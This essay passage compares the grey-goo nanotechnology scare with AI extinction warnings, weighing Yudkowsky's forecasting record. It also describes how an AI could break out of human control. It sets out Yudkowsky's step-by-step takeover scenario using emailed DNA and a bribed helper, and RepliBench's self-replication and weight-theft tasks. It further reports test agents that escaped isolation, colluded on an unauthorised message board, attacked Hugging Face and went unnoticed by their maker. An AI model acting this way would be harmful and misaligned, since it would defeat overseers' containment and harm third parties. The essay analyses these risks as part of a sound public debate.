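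Critics of the mirror-bacteria warning could have pointed to grey goo, a famous warning about tiny replicators that its author had, according to the Royal Society, taken back. In Ornes's account, Zhu and Ellington argued about feasibility and uncertainty instead. Perhaps grey goo did not occur to them, or perhaps they thought machines and bacteria were too different for the comparison to persuade anyone. There is no sign here that the old warning made the new one harder to believe. But this is a weak test, because the people who resented grey goo were mostly nanotechnologists and their funders, while the people judging mirror bacteria were mostly biologists.

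## Grey goo in the argument over AI warnings

Grey goo is more closely connected to the debate over artificial intelligence than to the one over mirror bacteria. Some of the people who now say that AI could kill everyone used to say similar things about nanotechnology, whereas most of the scientists who judged the mirror-bacteria warning had never had a stake in grey goo.

### From nanotechnology to AI

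Eliezer Yudkowsky was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute when he replied to Finney in May 2000, and his advice about replicators that year was to avoid publicity. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to *Book Review* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one.

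As Ben Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding MIRI, which at first meant to build a safe superintelligence in time to manage the danger. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky finished in 1999, when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology was powerful enough to destroy the planet and that somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. He believed Drexler expected nanotechnology around 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". He hoped superintelligence would arrive first.

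The 1999 essay was about people fighting wars with nanotechnology. In their 2004 article, Phoenix and Drexler gave no reason to worry less about such wars, since they too thought weapons were the main problem.

Drexler, who had written about assemblers and thinking machines together in 1986, returned to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He suggested that general intelligence might arrive as a collection of AI services, some of which would develop new services, rather than as one system with its own aims. Garfinkel names him among the critics of an argument Yudkowsky used in the mid-2010s, which drew conclusions about how advanced AI would behave from a theorem about rational choice.

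Drexler also thinks AI has revived his old project. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as the first step towards machines that position molecules. In his essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design was remarkably difficult for 40 years, until deep learning removed the obstacle. He still expects a long chain of developments between designed proteins and a factory, and he tells readers to treat the essay as a "heads-up" because "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He believes AI has opened up ways of reducing risk. Drexler and Yudkowsky came out of the same small movement with very different views of AI, so its members did not necessarily expect disaster.

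The online essay *Grey Goo Requires AI* argues that self-replicating machines are dangerous only because they might develop intelligence or change their behaviour, so people can work on AI safety without worrying separately about nanotechnology. But the smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people without any intelligence, and a mirror bacterium would not need intelligence to be dangerous either.

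### Nanomachines in the takeover scenario

The best-known version of the AI warning that uses nanotechnology is Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could gain overwhelming power from almost any contact with the world. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) His usual example runs like this:

1. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order.
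2. It bribes or persuades somebody, who does not know that an AI is behind the request, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds better machines.
4. Those machines build "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread on high-altitude winds, get into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

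The last step resembles Freitas's gray dust, which would also live on air and sunlight. Yudkowsky described the scenario as a lower bound, meaning a very capable AI could do at least this well and might find something better.

Phoenix and Drexler's main reassurance in 2004 was that a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build and that people would have little incentive to build one. An AI that wanted people out of its way would have the incentive, and Yudkowsky assumes that it would be clever enough to overcome the difficulty. Someone could therefore agree with the whole 2004 article and still find his scenario plausible. The disagreement is then about what an AI would want and be able to do, rather than about molecular machines.

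Part of the scenario has become more plausible. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and who became quieter after the AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict their shapes. But predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a set of proteins that will assemble themselves into a working factory.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept this analysis out of their book and put it in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Like Drexler, they begin with living things, pointing out that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. They then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution, which can only keep small accidental changes that help immediately. By their figures, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of becoming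 universal, and those that succeed take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution has also had to work mostly with proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A replicator made from stronger materials, they write, could go through living cells as a lawnmower goes through grass.

The article *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* disputes one detail of the comparison between flesh and stronger materials, the suggestion that stronger bone would help an animal very little if its muscles tear first. The critic argues that stronger bone could do the same job with less weight, which would be a real evolutionary advantage. If so, evolution has missed a useful improvement. That fits the supplement's claim that evolution cannot reach many good designs, but it could also mean that stronger materials are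 hard to grow inside a living body.

Yudkowsky and Soares think replicators like those in Drexler's *Nanosystems* could double every hour and spread invisibly until nearly everyone had inhaled one, then release botulinum toxin, which can kill in doses of a millionth of a gram. The supplement also cites Freitas for machines that would black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". This combines two of his cases. The dust that blocked the sun in two days took its carbon from the air, and the replicators that consumed the biosphere did not darken the sky.

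Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Drexler had used much the same remark against Smalley. The remark doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede when they write that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than enthusiasts think.

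### What happened when people tried

The most detailed objections come from *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an article by a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale. The physicist looked into what had become of the Nanofactory Collaboration, an attempt to build a nanofactory that began in the early 2000s, with Freitas and Merkle as its leading figures. The project planned to place atoms mechanically on diamond, assemble complicated structures and run many assemblers in parallel by 2023, then sell working nanofactories by 2030.

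Almost all the work was theoretical. In a typical paper, the researchers simulated a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms and placed them on a diamond surface. Lowering the tool was easy, because bonding the carbon to the surface released about 3 electronvolts, a unit suited to the energy of single chemical bonds. Lifting it away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by pulling. But the carbon could come away with the tool, because pulling it off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. In the simulation the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The researchers later reported that a more advanced simulation had succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe. Two tools could also fuse if they touched.

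This is an example of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem in one reaction. The physicist compared it to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had joined the project after criticising its proposals, led the only team that did experiments. His group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. The microscope tips were difficult to repair after touching such a hard material, and without a clear image nobody could tell whether a reaction had worked. The team switched to silicon and did much better, but the wider project seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said that people were "a long, long, loooong way" from it and that nobody had yet used a microscope's needle to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional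 structure. The article's guess was that a nanofactory would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came.

The project was short of money, and one experimental team is a small sample. The project's failure is good evidence that diamond is a bad material to start with, but weaker evidence against factories made from something else. Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins, although it ends with machines made of something like diamond. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, he had been telling a similar story, also beginning with emailed DNA, for at least ten years.

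One reply is that AI would speed up the research. A reader of the article argued that the question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years. This reader gave about a 50 percent chance to something "super powerful," but only 5 percent to a factory made of diamond-like material. The physicist thought it more than 95 percent likely that a self-replicator more impressive than bacteria was possible in principle. But an AI would need experiments. It would have to work at human pace if people ran them, and people would need years to build an automated laboratory. A single accurate simulation can also occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

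Both called their numbers guesses. Behind them is a disagreement about whether nanotechnology mainly lacks ideas or experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem can mostly be solved by thinking. The diamond project suggests otherwise, because the trouble with the microscope tips did not show up in any of the theoretical papers. A superintelligence might foresee such trouble, but nobody can say how much.

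### Whether the argument needs nanomachines

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book. They deliberately left a general ability to build things atom by atom out of the takeover scenario in the book's second part. They still expect a superintelligence to invent something at least as powerful, but they think people would lose even if it could not.

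This is a reasonable reply, and it was not an afterthought. *AGI Ruin* already presented nanotechnology as an example of a more general claim a year before the physicist's objections appeared. But how much the argument loses without the example depends on how convincing the other routes are. Suppose the nanotechnology route works with probability *p*, some other route works with probability *q*, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one works is

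1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 90 percent, the chance is 95 percent, and removing nanotechnology lowers it only to 90 percent. If *q* is 20 percent instead, removing nanotechnology lowers the chance from 60 percent to 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reply mainly satisfies people who already think an AI could win by hacking, persuasion or engineered disease.

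Dropping nanotechnology from the argument would also change how a takeover might happen. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone suddenly falling dead within the same second. Without machines hidden in every bloodstream, an AI would probably need longer, and for some of that time it would depend on power stations, factories and people. People might then notice and fight back. A warning about extinction could still be justified, but people would have some chance of preventing it.

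*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology in a second way. Yudkowsky thinks that people would need an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that they must get it right on the first critical try because a failure would leave nobody to try again. His example of a task that hard is building nanotechnology, which he says an AI could not learn from a million failed attempts because each would be too expensive. Another difficult task would work as an example here too, but readers who think nanotechnology is impossible may not notice that.

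### Grey goo as a sceptic's example

Sceptics of AI warnings can point to grey goo as a famous predicted catastrophe that never came. The blogger D.H. (2025) makes the comparison directly in *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo*. He describes *Engines of Creation* as a book about a technology that might amplify itself beyond human control and that everyone had better understand or be left behind, then reveals that he is not talking about AI. He had read several articles about the book in the 1980s and was mildly shocked to realise that he had forgotten about it.

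D.H. thinks people came to believe that assemblers were near because feedback loops are "catnip" for a certain kind of mind, including his own. People who enjoy programs that print their own source code are quick to imagine machines that build themselves, or AI that writes better AI. The idea appeals to them so much that they overlook its assumptions. Grey goo assumed that a universal assembler was possible, that people could build one, and that it could carry its own instructions and work alone. D.H. sees the same excitement in *Frankenstein*, which Mary Shelley wrote after experimenters had made dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity. He considers such speculation worthwhile, but he wants people to examine the assumptions again when they decide what to do now.

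This is good advice, but it is weaker evidence against AI warnings than it first appears. A nuclear chain reaction is also a feedback loop, and physicists who found that idea compelling were right. D.H. has explained why people might believe in a feedback loop too easily, but showing that they are mistaken requires evidence about the particular loop.

Garfinkel's criticism is more personal. He does not discuss grey goo by name, but he lists Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast first among several dramatic predictions he considers overconfident. The second, from 2001, was that Yudkowsky's own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel argues that readers should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the estimates of other people who have thought hard about AI. He admits that he picked the examples to make his case and that it might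 be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at twenty. He also takes the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

In 1999 Yudkowsky mistook one impressive laboratory result for a sign that the whole machine was close. He recalled a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate matter, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035, but he forecast an earlier date because microscopes could already move single atoms. Joy made a similar mistake a year later with molecular circuits.

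AI safety researchers answered Garfinkel in the comments. One agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. The researcher argued that people who avoid big claims look reliable mainly because they have said little that anyone could check. Readers, on this view, should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still pay special attention to the dangers he identifies. Garfinkel replied that being innovative and giving good probabilities are separate skills.

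Another researcher showed why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from an engineered disease makes a difference in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, it makes a difference in more than half. A funder who believed the first figure would abandon nearly all work on preventing extinction from other causes. A poor forecasting record is therefore a good reason to discount someone's probabilities, though it may not justify ignoring their arguments.

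### Does the old warning count against the new one?

Yudkowsky and MIRI do have ties to the circle around Drexler, and such ties are part of the case for treating grey goo as a reason to doubt AI warnings. But concern about AI has spread well beyond that circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, rejects such fears. Leading AI researchers are therefore divided, whereas Smalley and most other leading nanotechnologists dismissed grey goo. A sceptic who attributes the whole AI warning to the people around Drexler has to explain why Hinton and Bengio support it.

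Nobody has built the replicators that Drexler warned about, so the absence of a disaster proves little either way. But Yudkowsky's forecast of 2010 and Joy's of 2020 were wrong, since both dates have passed without an assembler.

How much a wrong forecast should cost the person who made it depends on how sure they were. Imagine two kinds of forecaster, equally common. When the careful kind says something is 95 percent likely, it fails to happen 5 percent of the time, and when the overconfident kind says so, it fails half the time. A forecaster says 95 percent and is wrong. The chance that this is a careful one falls from 50 percent to

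0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9 percent

One confident forecast that proves wrong is enough to change how readers should treat the same person's next claim of 95 percent certainty. Yudkowsky called 2010 a guess, so that forecast should damage his credibility less. The calculation also doesn't apply to Hinton, who never made that forecast.

Defenders can add that the grey goo warning was revised publicly, and Drexler did explain in print what had changed in his designs. This defence is weaker for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003 but had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. Garfinkel could not tell when Yudkowsky had stopped expecting nanotechnology to arrive so soon.

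The experiments on AI headlines and distraction did not test whether the memory of grey goo makes people doubt warnings about AI. D.H. had read about grey goo with interest and still forgot it, which suggests that the effect on the general public is small. Grey goo probably has more influence on people who already know Yudkowsky's history, and many of them have other reasons for their opinion of him.

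### Systems that people can test

The most important difference is that AI systems exist as of late 2026, so researchers can give a model a task and see what it does. Drexler's critics and supporters had to argue about a machine that nobody could examine.

Researchers have tested some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks. These cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files from the computers that hold them, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at that time succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine when the institute counted just the hardest versions. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Newer models are far more capable.

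An AI that copied itself would still resemble von Neumann's machine in its tank of ready-made parts, because it could spread only to computers that people had built and were supplying with electricity. But the internet has far more of what an AI would need to copy itself than a meadow has for an assembler. It holds millions of suitable computers, many of them badly protected, so an AI could spread without having to make computers from raw materials.

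AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have also caused real incidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

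The attack is evidence for some steps in the extinction argument. Agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, cooperated in ways their makers had not intended, and went undetected by the company running them. But it was not a small version of the extinction scenario, because METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them, and OpenAI was able to contain them afterwards. An accident in which a real replicator escaped its tank and died in the soil would have been similar evidence in the grey goo debate. It would have shown that escapes happen, but people would still have argued over whether a hardier machine could survive.

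Nobody has observed an AI trying to take over the world, let alone one that could have succeeded. The final steps of the warning still rest on argument, as grey goo did. Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try implies that they always will, because no one would survive a test that confirmed them. But researchers can check the earlier steps, and the answers could go either way. If more capable models stayed more reliably within their limits, even when they had a chance to get away with breaking them, that would be a reason to worry less, whereas no one could ever have collected similar evidence about assemblers.

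### When the people giving the warning change their minds

People who warn about AI have already begun to revise their warnings. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicted AI outperforming the best human programmers by early 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. By the end of 2025 the team expected both to happen several years later than in the scenario. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates earlier, after estimating that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

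A later forecast date for superintelligence is a reason to think there is more time to prepare, but it has no direct bearing on what a superintelligence would do once built. Treating the new date as a withdrawal of the whole warning would repeat the mistake the Royal Society's working group made in 2004, when it treated Drexler's change of mind about accidents as a retraction of everything.

Repeated changes can still reveal something about the forecasters. Good probabilities should rise about as often as they fall, because if readers could predict a fall, the forecaster should already have lowered the probability. Dates are a little different, since an honest forecaster may have to keep pushing them back. If an invention has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the date by which it is more likely than not to have come stays about six and a half years away for as long as it has not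 arrived. The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates in both directions in response to measurements, which is a better sign than the repeated postponement of fusion power, often said to be 20 years away.

When someone drops a mechanism from a warning, rather than a date, the effect on the conclusion depends on how much it relied on that mechanism. Drexler's laboratory accident required free-floating replicators, so that part of his warning lost its support once manufacturing no longer needed them. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires only that an AI have some way to overpower people, and he offers several.

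He has also changed his wording, and the change is harder to evaluate than Drexler's revision in 2004. Replying to the physicist's article, he said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build with diamond. The physicist answered that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase gave readers nothing to look up. Drexler had named a different machine, and other people could work out what followed from it, but "covalently bonded" is a new label for the same machine and does not answer the chemical objection.

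If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, the dates forecast in *AI 2027* will have proved wrong, as Joy's forecast did, but the claim that superintelligence would be deadly will still be untested.
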